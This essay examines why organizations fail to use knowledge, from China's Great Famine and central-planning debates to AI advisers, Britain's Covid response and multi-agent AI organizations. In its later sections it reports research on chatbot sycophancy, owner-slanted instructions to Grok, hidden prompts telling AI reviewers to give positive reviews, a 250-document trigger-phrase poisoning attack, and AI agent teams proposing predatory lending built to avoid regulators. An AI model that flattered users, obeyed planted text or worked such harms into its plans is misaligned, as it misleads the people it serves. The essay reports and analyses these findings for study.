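Fan and colleagues argue that the central government did not learn of the famine until late 1960, although provincial officials already knew. As in the study of bankers' house purchases, which Xiong also worked on, they infer what people knew from what they did. Beijing decided how much grain each province had to send away, and from 1958 provincial officials decided how much of the rest to sell back to hungry villages.

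In 1959 or even earlier, provincial officials sold more grain back to the villages where the famine was worse. Beijing did not reduce its demands on the worst-hit provinces until 1961, and in 1959 it took more from provinces whose harvests had fallen further. When relief came in 1961, deaths fell from 10 million the year before to about 2 million, although the countryside had less grain per head than in any year since 1958.

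Accurate figures existed at lower levels of government. Xue Muqiao, who had run the national statistics bureau, recalled advising his provincial directors to report whatever pleased their leaders but to keep the true numbers in case Beijing asked for them. In the prefecture of Xinyang, where at least a million people died, local leaders tried to hide the famine and stop refugees from leaving. Mao learned of the famine there on 24 October 1960, according to Fan and colleagues, and then asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw.

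Some historians think Mao knew much earlier. Frank Dikötter writes in *Mao's Great Leap to Famine* that Mao received many reports of the horror and still pressed for more grain. Zhou (2016) concludes from Chinese archives in *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence* that the failure of the Great Leap quickly became evident and that people purposefully ignored it.

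The grain transfers show that Beijing did not act, but not whether it knew about the famine. Fan and colleagues infer ignorance from inaction by assuming that Mao would not have let millions of peasants starve, since the party's power rested on peasant support. That assumption is plausible, but it is the point in dispute. Their other evidence is the decision to plant less grain, which makes no sense for a government that expects a shortage. But Mao proposed it in 1958, so it shows that he was too optimistic then and is weak evidence of what he knew in 1960.

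Bernstein takes a position between these views. He argues that Stalin's government deliberately squeezed the Soviet peasants before the famine of 1932–33, while the Chinese government took too much grain because it misjudged the harvest. In his account, Chinese officials who had promised impossible quotas then concealed the shortages. In 1962 Mao said the state had insisted there was grain where there was not enough.

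Even an honest leader would have had to discount what officials told him. In a 1993 model by the economist Canice Prendergast, a worker whose boss judges him subjectively tells the boss what she already believes. She knows this and corrects for it, so she loses information but isn't misled on average. Tan made such a correction in his report to Mao, but it was far too small.

### When each explanation needs the other

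Fan and colleagues argue that the grain quotas were not too rigid and that the system could adjust if Beijing knew about a bad harvest. When floods hit Hubei province in 1954, its quota fell from 1.95 to 1.5 million tonnes, and the state also sent it 0.45 million tonnes. In every year from 1954 to 1962 except 1959 and 1960, provinces with worse harvests gave up less grain. Meng and colleagues also mention the 1954 shortfalls but stress that the relief was not proportional to the losses.

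Perhaps the difference was that a flood is hard to hide and nobody expects an official to have prevented it. A poor harvest in 1959 would have cast doubt on Mao's policy and on the official's own earlier claims.

But rigid quotas were partly a defence against false reports. Local leaders had often understated harvests to keep grain for themselves or their villages and to keep future quotas low, and at other times had overstated them to win favour. If the quota does not depend on the report, neither lie changes how much grain the state takes. The example with two regions shows what happens in a bad year if the planner instead divides up the harvest the regions report.

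| Food in a bad year, in tonnes | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotas fixed in advance | 94 | 107 | 134 |
| Quotas follow honest reports | 112 | 112 | 112 |
| A claims 250 instead of 200 | 79 | 129 | 129 |
| A claims 150 instead of 200 | 145 | 95 | 95 |

Flexible quotas save everyone if the reports are true. If A's leader claims a normal harvest to impress Beijing, his people end up worse off than under the fixed quota. If he hides a quarter of the harvest, B and the city go hungry.

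If Fan and colleagues are right that quotas followed forecasts from 1958, China gave up some of this protection just when the rewards for exaggeration were highest. The two accounts then fit together better than either team suggests. Exaggerated reports raised the quotas, and after setting them, the state had no reliable way to learn that the harvest had failed.

### The argument over planning

A 2010 Marginal Revolution blog post, *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61*, calls an early version of Meng and colleagues' paper an applied study of Mises and Hayek. Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that a socialist state could not use its resources efficiently. If the state owns all the land and machines, nobody trades them, so they have no market prices. A planner then cannot tell whether a tonne of steel is worth more in a tractor or in a bridge.

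Oskar Lange argued in 1936 that a planning board could find the right prices by trial and error. It would announce a price for steel and tell managers to treat it as fixed. The board would then raise the price if managers ordered more steel than there was, or lower it if steel piled up. Abba Lerner made a similar case in 1938.

Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that a central planning board could never have the knowledge it needed. Much of the knowledge that matters in an economy is local and short-lived, such as which lorry is about to make a journey half empty, or who has spare stock when supplies fail. People often cannot put such knowledge into words, let alone send it to a board in time. Hayek concluded that the people who have it should make the decisions, using market prices to judge what others need.

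China's planners had no market price for grain. Fan and colleagues point out that in open markets, a sharp rise in prices would have revealed the shortages. That would not necessarily have fed anyone, because high prices do not help people who cannot pay them. In the Bengal famine of 1943, farm labourers starved partly because they could not afford food from regions with a surplus.

Lange's scheme also relied on managers to follow the board's rules, and later economists asked why they would. A factory that beats its target tends to get a higher one next year, so its manager has reason to hide how much it could produce. Chinese officials who understated their harvests had the same reason. In 1972 Leonid Hurwicz generalized the problem, calling an arrangement incentive-compatible if everyone does best by following its rules, which for reports means telling the truth. An arrangement is not incentive-compatible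 if the people who report figures to the board gain by changing them, even if the board can do any calculation.

### Whether AI favours central control

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens Hayek's case in two ways. It turns local knowledge into data that a headquarters can store and copy, for example by learning from sales records or transcripts of skilled workers. It also lets one decision-maker process far more of that data.

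Their model has a headquarters and several local managers, as in a chain of cafés. A manager can put effort into learning what the neighbourhood likes, but no contract can specify this effort. If she owns the café, she can keep using what she has learned even if she quarrels with the chain, so she tries harder. In the model, local ownership is better as long as local knowledge stays in the managers' heads.

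If headquarters can acquire the knowledge too, the answer depends on how much it gains by running the cafés together. Let λ be the number of times more valuable effort becomes with central coordination, and α the share of its value that a manager could realize alone. If there are N cafés and headquarters can keep track of K of them, central ownership is better whenever

λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)].

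Suppose there are ten cafés and α is 0.2. If headquarters can keep track of only five, central ownership is sure to be better only if coordination makes effort about 2.5 times as valuable. If AI lets it keep track of all ten, 1.25 times is enough.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list forces that favour local decisions. People still do better than machines at some manual and visual tasks, and in rare situations where machines have little data. Distance delays communication, so a rover on Mars has to act on its own. Laws may require a human to decide, and people may want a human judge even if a machine would be as good. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the technical limits to matter less as AI improves, but think local decisions may keep an advantage in turbulent times.

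Their early evidence comes mostly from older information technology. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at its headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart's head office used sales data sent by satellite to decide what each shop would stock. The four largest American retailers' share of sales has risen from under 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent today. Firms that invest heavily in information technology have also grown larger.

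This fits their theory but only weakly supports it. A large firm can leave many decisions to its branches, and retailers also grew through mergers. In the one example of AI in charge, Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in 2025, and the shop failed to make a profit. Today's models are much more capable, so we can infer little from that result about what AI can do now.

For China's famine, the most important gap in the model is that it leaves out lying. In the model, headquarters has local knowledge once that knowledge becomes data. But harvest reports were data too, and they were false because the officials who wrote them gained by exaggerating. Walmart's sales records are more trustworthy mainly because they come from customers' payments at the till, which a shop manager can't easily invent. AI would help a planner most where it can draw on records like these.

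Some social scientists doubt that AI solves the old problem of planning. They argue that AI, like markets and bureaucracies, is a social technology that works by compressing a complicated world into simpler summaries. Every summary leaves something out, and whoever designs it gains power over the people it describes. Average calories in the Chinese countryside were one such summary, which hid the fact that some regions were starving. A statistical model has a similar weakness, because training it to do well on common cases can make it worse on rare ones, such as the harvest of 1959, and it may give no sign that a case is unusual.

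Brynjolfsson and Hitzig share the concern about power. Large firms can lobby more effectively, and those that run the AI systems people use to find information can influence what the public knows. If AI makes education pay less, people may also learn fewer of the skills democracy depends on. China in 1959 is an extreme case of influence over public information. The state controlled the press, which reported record harvests, so neither Beijing nor the public could learn from it that people were starving.

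### What better computation could have prevented

Computers could have shortened the delay. If Beijing had received true harvest figures within days, it could have cut the quotas in November 1959, before most of the deaths. Meng and colleagues' estimate of 32 to 43 percent is a rough guide to the share of deaths this might have prevented, provided that the leaders acted on the figures. They could have done so, because the state's granaries still held about 16.5 million tonnes of grain in 1960.

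Computers could also have exposed some of the lies. Meng and colleagues' method estimates harvests from weather, soil, land and population, without using that year's harvest reports, and it accounts for 93 percent of the variation in harvests outside the Great Leap years. A planner with such a model would have seen that Shandong could not have grown four times its real harvest. He would probably still have missed part of the drop in the 1959 harvest, because the model does not include the number of farmers who had left to make steel.

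But people could doubt a claimed yield of 450 tonnes of rice a hectare without a computer. The purges of 1957 had removed many of the state's statisticians, Mao had cut the top committee's meetings from twice a week to six a year, and the provincial bureaus kept their true figures to themselves. An AI system in Beijing would have received the same reports as Tan. If it had contradicted them, its operators would have had to decide whether to show Mao the result. And if Dikötter is right that Mao knew and wanted the grain anyway, better figures would have changed little.

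Some of the measures that saved lives did not depend on what the central government knew. From the summer of 1960, the state again let households store and cook their own food and plant strips of sweet potatoes, and it sometimes ignored illegal grain trading. Peasants could then act on what they knew about their own hunger. But ending the famine required large shipments of grain to the countryside in 1961, along with imports. With accurate figures, the central government could have arranged both much sooner.

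## Whether AI advisers would be heeded, and whom they would serve

An accurate estimate of China's 1959 harvest would have saved lives only if somebody had dared to show it to Mao and he had acted on it. Carl Shulman, who studies the effects of advanced AI, thinks AI advisers could largely overcome both obstacles. In a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he argued that superhuman advisers whom people had reason to trust would have prevented most of the harm from Covid-19.

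### Shulman's argument

Shulman thinks it would have been worth spending about $100 billion a year on prevention before the COVID-19 outbreak. The pandemic did more than $10 trillion of damage, and specialists had long named coronaviruses as a likely cause of a future pandemic. Spending $100 billion a year pays for itself if it cuts the yearly risk of a $10 trillion disaster by 1 percentage point.

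In Wuhan, local officials may have held back news of the outbreak to protect their careers. An AI adviser in Beijing could have detected the outbreak from hospital reports and newspapers, and forecast the damage to the party's reputation. An AI adviser in Wuhan could have told local officials what the country needed from them. Its advice would also have protected them, since it is hard to punish someone for following advice that his superiors trust.

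In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention developed a faulty test while preventing others from testing. An AI adviser could have shown the president how this threatened his re-election and which objections to overrule. Governments also spent too little on producing vaccines before the trials finished. Shulman estimates that European countries that haggled over vaccine prices lost 10 or 100 dollars for every dollar they saved.

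An official who pays for a vaccine that turns out not to work may be disgraced, while one who orders too little can often escape notice. Shulman thinks that if a public adviser had a proven record, voters would judge a politician much more harshly for ignoring what everyone knew to be the best estimate when things went wrong. If he is right, better knowledge can also weaken conflicting incentives, since what officials gain depends partly on what voters know.

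The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, was less sure, because even a clever adviser might be unable to answer some social questions without experiments that nobody can run. Shulman replied that some people already forecast such things better than others, so skill makes a difference. Wiblin also doubted that people would trust the advice. Shulman answered that not everyone has to. Leaders could rely on systems that their own allies had built or checked, and even 5 percent of voters could have an enormous effect if such advice led them to switch sides.

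Wiblin then pointed out that politics is a contest. In 2020, he said, the Democrats had less reason than President Trump to want a vaccine before the election, and could have asked their own AI advisers how to delay it. Shulman replied that most people would find such sabotage horrible, and that it works only when voters blame the wrong party, a mistake that good AI advisers would help voters avoid.

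This reply requires two kinds of adviser, one that a president listens to because it works for him and another that voters trust because it doesn't. The president can ask his adviser how to shift the blame for a failure as easily as how to prevent one. If leaders get good advisers before voters do, or if voters prefer advisers that flatter their party, the leaders' advisers could make politics worse. Shulman concedes that people like news that favors their own side, but his best guess is that AI will greatly improve public understanding.

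### What Britain did not know

Britain's response to the pandemic offers a partial test, because in 2020 ministers already had respected advisers and said publicly that they were following their advice. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), a panel that advises the government in a crisis, met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022. Heather Hallett, the former judge who chairs the public inquiry into the pandemic, judged SAGE's advice to be of high quality in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025). But in her statement on the same findings, *Module 2 Report*, she summed up the response of the country's four governments as "too little, too late".

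Until the middle of March, the scientists themselves did not know how far the virus had spread, because Britain could test so few people. According to Pym (*England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment*), the attempt to contain the virus had failed by 12 March, but the experts had not realized this and so did not recommend a change. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, also did not want Britain to be the first country to give up on containment. A government paper from that time, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), proposed that ministers delay two of the measures by one to three weeks, "when the overall effect would probably be better".

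The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report* adds that until 14 and 15 March, Whitty and Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, recommended waiting until infections were closer to their peak. They thought the public might tire of restrictions that came too early. The government introduced voluntary restrictions on 16 March and a compulsory lockdown on 23 March.

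Hallett cites modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48 percent, or about 23,000. In GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, Heneghan and Jefferson object that such a model is a "what if" exercise and cannot support so exact a number. They are right about the precision, but if infections double every three days, they grow fivefold in a week, so the delay probably caused many deaths even if the true figure is quite different.

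An AI adviser would also have lacked the tests. It might have inferred the spread sooner from deaths and hospital admissions, and it would have had less reason to avoid being first. Its most useful advice in February might have been to test a random sample of the population and to act before the results were certain.

The scientists also left out lockdowns. John Edmunds, one of the modellers, told the Inquiry that his group had been slow to study them in detail because he was not sure that such radical measures were politically acceptable. The government had not stated its aims or what it would refuse to do, so the modellers guessed what it would accept. Nobody lied or gained from this. An AI system could have modelled a lockdown in January along with the other options, because it would not have had to ration a few experts' time.

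Earlier planning had the same gap. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 30 November 2023*, the hearing of former health secretary Matt Hancock, describes plans that assumed the government would deal with the consequences of a pandemic without trying to suppress it. The Independent's *Revealed* reports that an earlier plan for a coronavirus outbreak existed, but those handling the crisis in early 2020 did not know of it. Any system that could search the government's files would have found it in seconds. David King, a former chief scientific adviser, believes the plan would have saved tens of thousands of lives, though he helped develop it.

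### What ministers did not understand

Boris Johnson, the prime minister, struggled with the arithmetic of doubling. In July 2020 Vallance wrote in his private notes that Johnson "just couldn't get it". In May he had written that Johnson was confused about the different types of test, because "he holds it in his head for a session and then it goes". Vallance did not think Johnson was the only one, and other witnesses said that many ministers lacked confidence with technical material.

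Ministers also mistook scenarios for forecasts. A forecast predicts what will happen, while a scenario estimates what would happen under a given assumption, such as how many people would need intensive care if the government did nothing. In autumn 2020 the government used worst-case scenarios to help justify a second lockdown. When those scenarios didn't occur, newspapers and some politicians attacked the modellers as if they had been forecasts.

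An AI adviser that could explain a graph at any hour, as often as needed, would probably have helped. But a prime minister who forgets the explanation by the next meeting may find it easier to ask what he should do and accept the answer.

Ministers had even less help with the economic costs of a lockdown. The Treasury had no model of how a pandemic would affect the economy, and no estimate of the jobs or output that would be lost with or without a lockdown. Its chief economic adviser, Clare Lombardelli, said there were too many unknowns, above all how people would behave. Hallett notes that the Treasury did not consult SAGE's behavioural scientists. Dominic Cummings, then Johnson's adviser, told the Inquiry that the Treasury "could not and would not" produce such an analysis, which leaves open whether it was unable or unwilling. Cummings is not a neutral witness, since the Inquiry criticized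 his behaviour.

### What was known and delayed

Ignorance is a poor explanation for the failures of autumn 2020. By then, scientists understood the virus much better, testing had improved, and all four UK governments had ample warning of a second wave. On 21 September, SAGE listed a short "circuit breaker" lockdown among measures to consider introducing immediately. England did not lock down again until 5 November. Hallett thinks an earlier circuit breaker could have shortened, or perhaps even prevented, the second lockdown.

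Johnson had other advice to choose from. The day before SAGE made its recommendation, he had met scientists who disagreed with the main view, including Heneghan. In a paper for the chancellor, the Treasury called a circuit breaker "catastrophic" and advised him to "push back strongly", but did not analyse what would happen without one. The paper was strategic communication, or at least advocacy, and the lack of an economic model made it harder to challenge.

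The episode bears on Shulman's claim about blame. The government published SAGE's advice on 12 October, and the next day the leader of the opposition, Keir Starmer, called for a circuit breaker. Publication therefore made the advice more awkward to ignore, but Johnson still held out for almost three more weeks. Shulman could fairly reply that SAGE lacked the kind of track record he has in mind, and that dissenting scientists gave Johnson cover that a proven adviser would have taken away.

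The delay was also not necessarily selfish. SAGE's remit did not include the economy, and a minister could understand its advice perfectly and still give more weight to jobs or schooling. An adviser can work out how each choice would affect lives and jobs, but it can't settle how to weigh one against the other.

Conflict did more obvious damage in Northern Ireland, where rival parties share power. Advisers asked for a six-week circuit breaker in October, and ministers agreed to four weeks. They extended it by a week, let it lapse for a week, and then brought restrictions back for two more weeks. Cases rose by 25 percent around the week without restrictions, though the lapse may not have caused the rise. During a four-day meeting in November, ministers leaked confidential discussions, and the first minister, Arlene Foster, called for votes along community lines to make political points. Scotland's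 government, which had access to much the same science, quickly imposed strict local measures and avoided a national lockdown that autumn.

The government ignored some of what its own people knew. According to the Inquiry's summary, reprinted in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), Johnson allowed a culture in which the loudest voices prevailed and other colleagues, particularly women, were often ignored. An AI adviser might have made the quieter colleagues' points, or the loudest might have used it to push their own.

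### How officials use evidence

Most decisions are less contentious than a lockdown, and two teams of researchers have tested how officials treat evidence about small, cheap measures that hardly anyone opposes.

In "How Research Affects Policy", published in 2021, Jonas Hjort and three other economists ran experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Mayors and other officials were willing to pay to learn research findings, and changed their beliefs when they saw them. In a second experiment, the team invited randomly selected mayors to a short session on research showing that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes. Attending the session made the mayors' municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

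So ignorance was part of the problem, and a short presentation could fix some of it. But even though the letters cost little, bring in money and threaten nobody's job, most of the mayors who would not otherwise have sent them still did not send them after hearing the evidence.

"Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption", a 2024 article by Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos, covers 30 American cities that had run 73 randomized trials of changes to their letters and other messages to residents. Officials could hardly have been unaware of the evidence, since their own cities had produced it, but the cities later adopted the tested changes in only 27 percent of cases. Stronger evidence did not make adoption much more likely. Adoption depended most on whether the city had already been sending the message before the trial. Cities adopted the change 67 percent of the time if they had, and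 12 percent of the time if the trial had required a new message.

The three researchers attribute this mainly to inertia. A better sentence in an existing letter stays until somebody removes it, but a new letter needs a budget and somebody to send it every year. Inertia can come from either source of failure, because staff may have no time to organize a new mailing or no reason to bother. In both cases, an AI system that drafted the letter, found the addresses and scheduled the mailing would probably achieve more than one that only summarized the evidence.

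### AI advice to managers

The best-known trial of AI advice to business owners found no average benefit. Nicholas Otis and colleagues worked with 640 small-business owners in Kenya for five months. They gave a randomly chosen group an AI business adviser on WhatsApp, based on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and gave the rest a standard business guide. Revenue and profit rose by just over 15 percent for owners whose businesses had been doing well at the start, but fell by about 8 percent for those whose businesses had been doing badly.

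In a later version of the paper, Otis and colleagues found that the stronger and weaker owners had asked similar questions and received similar advice, though an early version had suggested that the weaker owners asked about harder problems. The two groups' results seemed to differ because of which suggestions they picked and how they carried them out. If an assistant suggests lower prices, more advertising and a new supplier, for example, a good manager knows which of these her shop can afford.

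*The Cybernetic Teammate*, a study in *Organization Science*, describes a trial with 791 professionals at the household goods maker Procter & Gamble. They worked for a day on real product problems from their own business units, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair had one member from research and one from the commercial side. People who worked alone with AI produced solutions about as good as those of pairs without it.

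Researchers working without AI tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but both produced more balanced proposals when they used AI. This is good evidence that an adviser can help combine the views of departments that, as March and Simon described, see only their own part of a problem. However, AI mainly improved people's ideas and did little to help them pick the best one. That fits the results from Kenya, where choosing among suggestions also seemed to be the hard part.

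AI advice can also make managers too sure of themselves. In a 2025 *Harvard Business Review* article, José Parra-Moyano and two co-authors described an experiment in which more than 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia a month ahead. Some then discussed their forecasts with colleagues, and others consulted ChatGPT. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and made worse forecasts than those who had talked to colleagues. A single company's share price is a narrow test, but executives tend to be cautious in front of peers who might think them foolish, and they don't have that reason for caution with a chatbot.

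Today's models are far more capable than the ones in these trials, so the average effects are probably out of date. The trials are also weak evidence about conflicting incentives, because everyone in them stood to gain from a good answer. But if a company such as Procter & Gamble concludes from the results that one person with AI does as well as two without it, it may eventually want fewer staff. Staff who expect this have the same reason to disparage the AI as Sialkot's cutters had to disparage the new die.

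### Flattery

A well-informed adviser may still tell people what they want to hear. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. Training can therefore teach a chatbot to agree with its users, a habit researchers call sycophancy. Prendergast's worker similarly tells his boss what she already believes because she decides his pay.

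Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found sycophancy in all five leading AI assistants they tested in 2023. Both human raters and the models trained to imitate their judgments sometimes rated a well-written flattering answer above a correct one.

In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or harming someone. In their experiments, people who discussed a personal quarrel with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up. They also rated the flattering model's answers higher and trusted it more, which gives companies a commercial reason to keep some of the flattery.

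AI companies also have reasons to limit flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it was far too flattering, and said it had given too much weight to users' short-term reactions. That August it reported that its new model, GPT-5, gave sycophantic answers to fewer than 6 percent of prompts designed to provoke them, down from 14.5 percent before. But the prompts were OpenAI's own, and a minister's leading questions may not resemble them.

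In a divided government, a flattering AI adviser could deepen the division. A minister leaning against a lockdown and a colleague leaning towards one would each get good arguments for their own view from the same system, and both would arrive at the next meeting more certain.

### Owners, instructions and planted evidence

An AI adviser may also favour the company that owns it or the customer who sets it up. Shulman's example is a regulator who asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI and gets an answer that suits OpenAI. A company can train such a preference into the model or write it into the system prompt, a set of instructions that users normally do not see.

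In February 2025, users of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, found that it had been instructed to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the instruction. That July, a new version of Grok sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering questions on controversial subjects. xAI said the model could identify its maker and had searched for its maker's views. An owner's views can therefore affect an AI's advice even if nobody orders it. Shulman, by contrast, had cited Grok as an AI built by conservatives that would still tell conservatives the truth about vaccines. It may well do so, but users would need a way to check.

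A neutral party to do the checking is hard to find. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese government four times as often as the American models used for comparison. The result is plausible, but the American government has an interest in how its companies' competitors look.

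People who control neither an AI system nor its instructions can try to influence it through what it reads. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* found 17 research papers containing text that told AI reviewers to give only positive reviews, hidden from human readers in white or tiny letters.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a Russian network of websites about a third of the time. Academic researchers who tested four chatbots later that year found such claims in only about 5 percent of answers, mainly on subjects that reliable sources had barely covered. NewsGuard had chosen claims that the network was known to spread, so its figure is a better measure of the worst cases than of ordinary use.

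Tampering with a model during training may not take much material. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 planted documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase. The number was about the same for models that differed in size by a factor of 20. But the experiment did not test whether 250 documents could produce a subtle political slant, which is much more complex than gibberish.

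For a government or a company, the larger risk may come from its own staff. An AI adviser inside a ministry reads mostly what officials write. Once officials know which figures influence its recommendations, they have the same reason to adjust them that Chinese officials had for adjusting harvest figures.

### Formal and real authority

A secretly slanted adviser may not change many minds. In an experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this moved opinion by the equivalent of only 1 percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved it by 21 points.

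This is reassuring about secret manipulation of the public, although 1 point can decide a close vote. It also suggests that anyone who can openly put a persuasive AI in front of many people has considerable power. But the experiment measured opinions that people already held on a political question. If the person who signs a decision never formed an opinion about it, an adviser can determine the decision without changing anyone's mind.

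The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole described this possibility in "Formal and Real Authority in Organizations" (1997). They distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision, which goes to whoever has the information. A boss who has not studied a question can overrule an informed subordinate but does not know when she should, so she will usually approve what he recommends, as long as their interests are close enough.

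A simple version of their model, with invented numbers, shows what happens as the adviser improves. A boss gains 10 if she finds the best option herself. Finding it with probability E takes effort equivalent to a loss of 5E². If she fails and the adviser has found a favourite option, she approves it and gains only 8, because their aims differ slightly. She chooses the level of effort that maximises her average net gain.

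| | Chance that she finds the best option herself | How often the adviser in effect decides | Her average gain after effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 100% | never | 5.0 |
| Adviser finds an option half the time | 60% | 20% | 5.8 |
| Adviser always finds an option | 20% | 80% | 8.2 |
| Same adviser, but its choice is now worth 3 to her and she does not notice | 20% | 80% | 4.2 |
| Same, but she notices | 70% | 30% | 5.5 |

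The better adviser makes her much better off, and she sensibly studies fewer questions herself. The adviser then decides four times out of five, though her formal authority is unchanged. If its aims later come to differ from hers, perhaps after an update or a new instruction from its owner, and she doesn't notice, she ends up worse off than with no adviser at all. If she does notice, and still knows how to study the questions herself, she can go back to doing so.

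Shulman counts it as an advantage that politicians could cite an AI adviser to deflect blame. British ministers did something similar with human advisers. They used a version of the phrase "following the science" at 15 of 30 press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020, and Alex Thomas, an expert witness, told the Inquiry that they had used it to hide their own role in unpopular decisions. Citing an AI adviser in this way would help politicians take unpopular steps that were right, but it would also make it harder for voters to hold anyone responsible for the wrong ones.

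The form of the advice also affects who has real authority. SAGE gave ministers a single agreed view. Mark Woolhouse, one of its modellers, thought this left them with too few options and so steered their decisions. Jonathan Van-Tam, a deputy chief medical officer, defended the practice, saying that a prime minister given a range of opinions would ask the advisers which one to listen to, and one person's view would decide the matter. Hallett recommended keeping the agreed view but adding levels of confidence and a menu of options. An AI adviser could easily produce such a menu, but the menu would preserve the minister's authority only if the minister had time to read it.

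### What a faithful adviser could change

A faithful adviser, one that honestly pursues what the people it serves intend, could have prevented several of Britain's failures in early 2020. It could have modelled a lockdown in January, found the forgotten plan, set out what was known about the economic costs and explained what a scenario was. Hardly anybody gained from these gaps, and most ministers would have welcomed the help. It could also have done much of the work that American cities never got round to after their trials.

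An AI adviser could have exposed, but not prevented, the failures that ministers knowingly caused. Northern Ireland's ministers had been told that four weeks of restrictions was too short. Exposure can still change what ministers do, but only through voters or colleagues who care, as when Starmer took up SAGE's published advice. Somebody also has to ask for the advice. The health department in Belfast controlled the flow of scientific advice to other ministers, and Foster later said they should have had more access to the minutes. Hallett found no evidence that they had requested the papers at the time.

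An adviser that faithfully serves one faction could make such conflicts worse. With a capable AI system, the Treasury could have written a far more persuasive paper against the circuit breaker, full of accurate figures that all supported its case. Ministers might have learned a great deal from the debate if the health department had an equally good system, but otherwise the Treasury would have had the advantage whether or not it was right. Even an honest adviser can have this effect if only one department may consult it or choose its questions.

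Hallett recommended that Northern Ireland's chief medical officer should advise independently and give up managing part of the health department. An AI adviser that one department buys, instructs and supplies with documents would have the same conflict between advising independently and working for the department. Shulman suggests that if AI systems one day serve as police or soldiers, rival parties should inspect them jointly and approve their motives by a large majority. He compares this to the body that oversees American elections, on which both main parties are represented. Governments could apply the same rule to AI advisers that ministers from different parties share. Those parties would have to agree on what the adviser should aim for, and Northern Ireland's ministers were unable to agree on their own aims even for six weeks.

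## Which failures remain in organizations made of AI agents

Northern Ireland's ministers answered to rival parties, so they wanted different things from the same advice. In an AI organization, several AI agents with different roles communicate and work towards a common goal. The owner can run every role on the same model and give every agent that goal, so the agents need not want different things. They also have no careers to protect and no friends to favor when buying supplies. If private interests caused most organizational failures, an AI organization should avoid most of them.

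Experiments published in 2026 show that many failures remain. An agent may lack information or lose track of it, its training or instructions may have given it a harmful goal, or agents that behave well alone may behave badly together.

### Consultants and programmers

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of agents on the same 12 tasks. Most of the researchers work at the AI company Anthropic, and the main experiments used its model Claude Opus 4.1.

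In ten of the tasks, a client asked a consultancy for a business proposal, such as a plan to cut costs. Each task drew on a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company, so there was always a profitable way to do harm. The team had managers, specialists and "interns", one of which searched the web, and its members worked by email. The single agent received the same list of roles and simulated a discussion between them before writing its proposal. Another AI model scored the proposals from 0 to 1 on business value, as in a consulting competition, and on ethics, based on the constitution that Anthropic trains Claude to follow.

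One client was a regional bank that wanted to earn more from consumer loans. The single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35. Shen and colleagues describe both proposals in a blog post about the study. The single agent recognized that targeting the most profitable customers would be predatory lending, and suggested programmes to improve customers' financial health instead. The team proposed to find customers in low-income zip codes and sell them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing offers. It added a compliance plan designed to attract as little regulatory attention as possible. The American lender Countrywide had to pay $335 million for a similar strategy.

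The other two tasks were software projects, in which a project manager divided the work among programmers who approved each other's code. One project was a system that recommended news articles, and false articles attracted more views. The other was a system that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one, so the system could save money by missing cases. On average, the teams again did better on the business goal and worse on ethics.

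Single agents refused tasks more often than teams did, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but this explains only about a fifth of the gap in ethics scores. Without the refusals, it fell from 2.92 points to 2.27 on the original seven-point scale. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin also scored single agents higher, giving them an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38, so the AI grader was not simply rewarding cautious language.

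### How the ethical goal got lost

The transcripts suggest two reasons for the teams' behaviour. The first is that dividing the work left no agent attending to the ethical goal. Agents with broad roles raised concerns, but those that searched the web or projected revenues did their part without considering the proposal as a whole. In the news task, single agents usually built in safeguards, such as a filter for headlines in capital letters, while teams almost never did. March and Simon described the same pattern in the departments of human organizations. The teams' failure was one of limited context, since the same model noticed the harm when it had the whole task.

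The instructions probably made this worse. The client's request stated the business goal, while the ethical goal came mostly from the model's training. A manager that splits a task into written assignments will pass on what the client asked for, but may leave out what every agent is already supposed to know.

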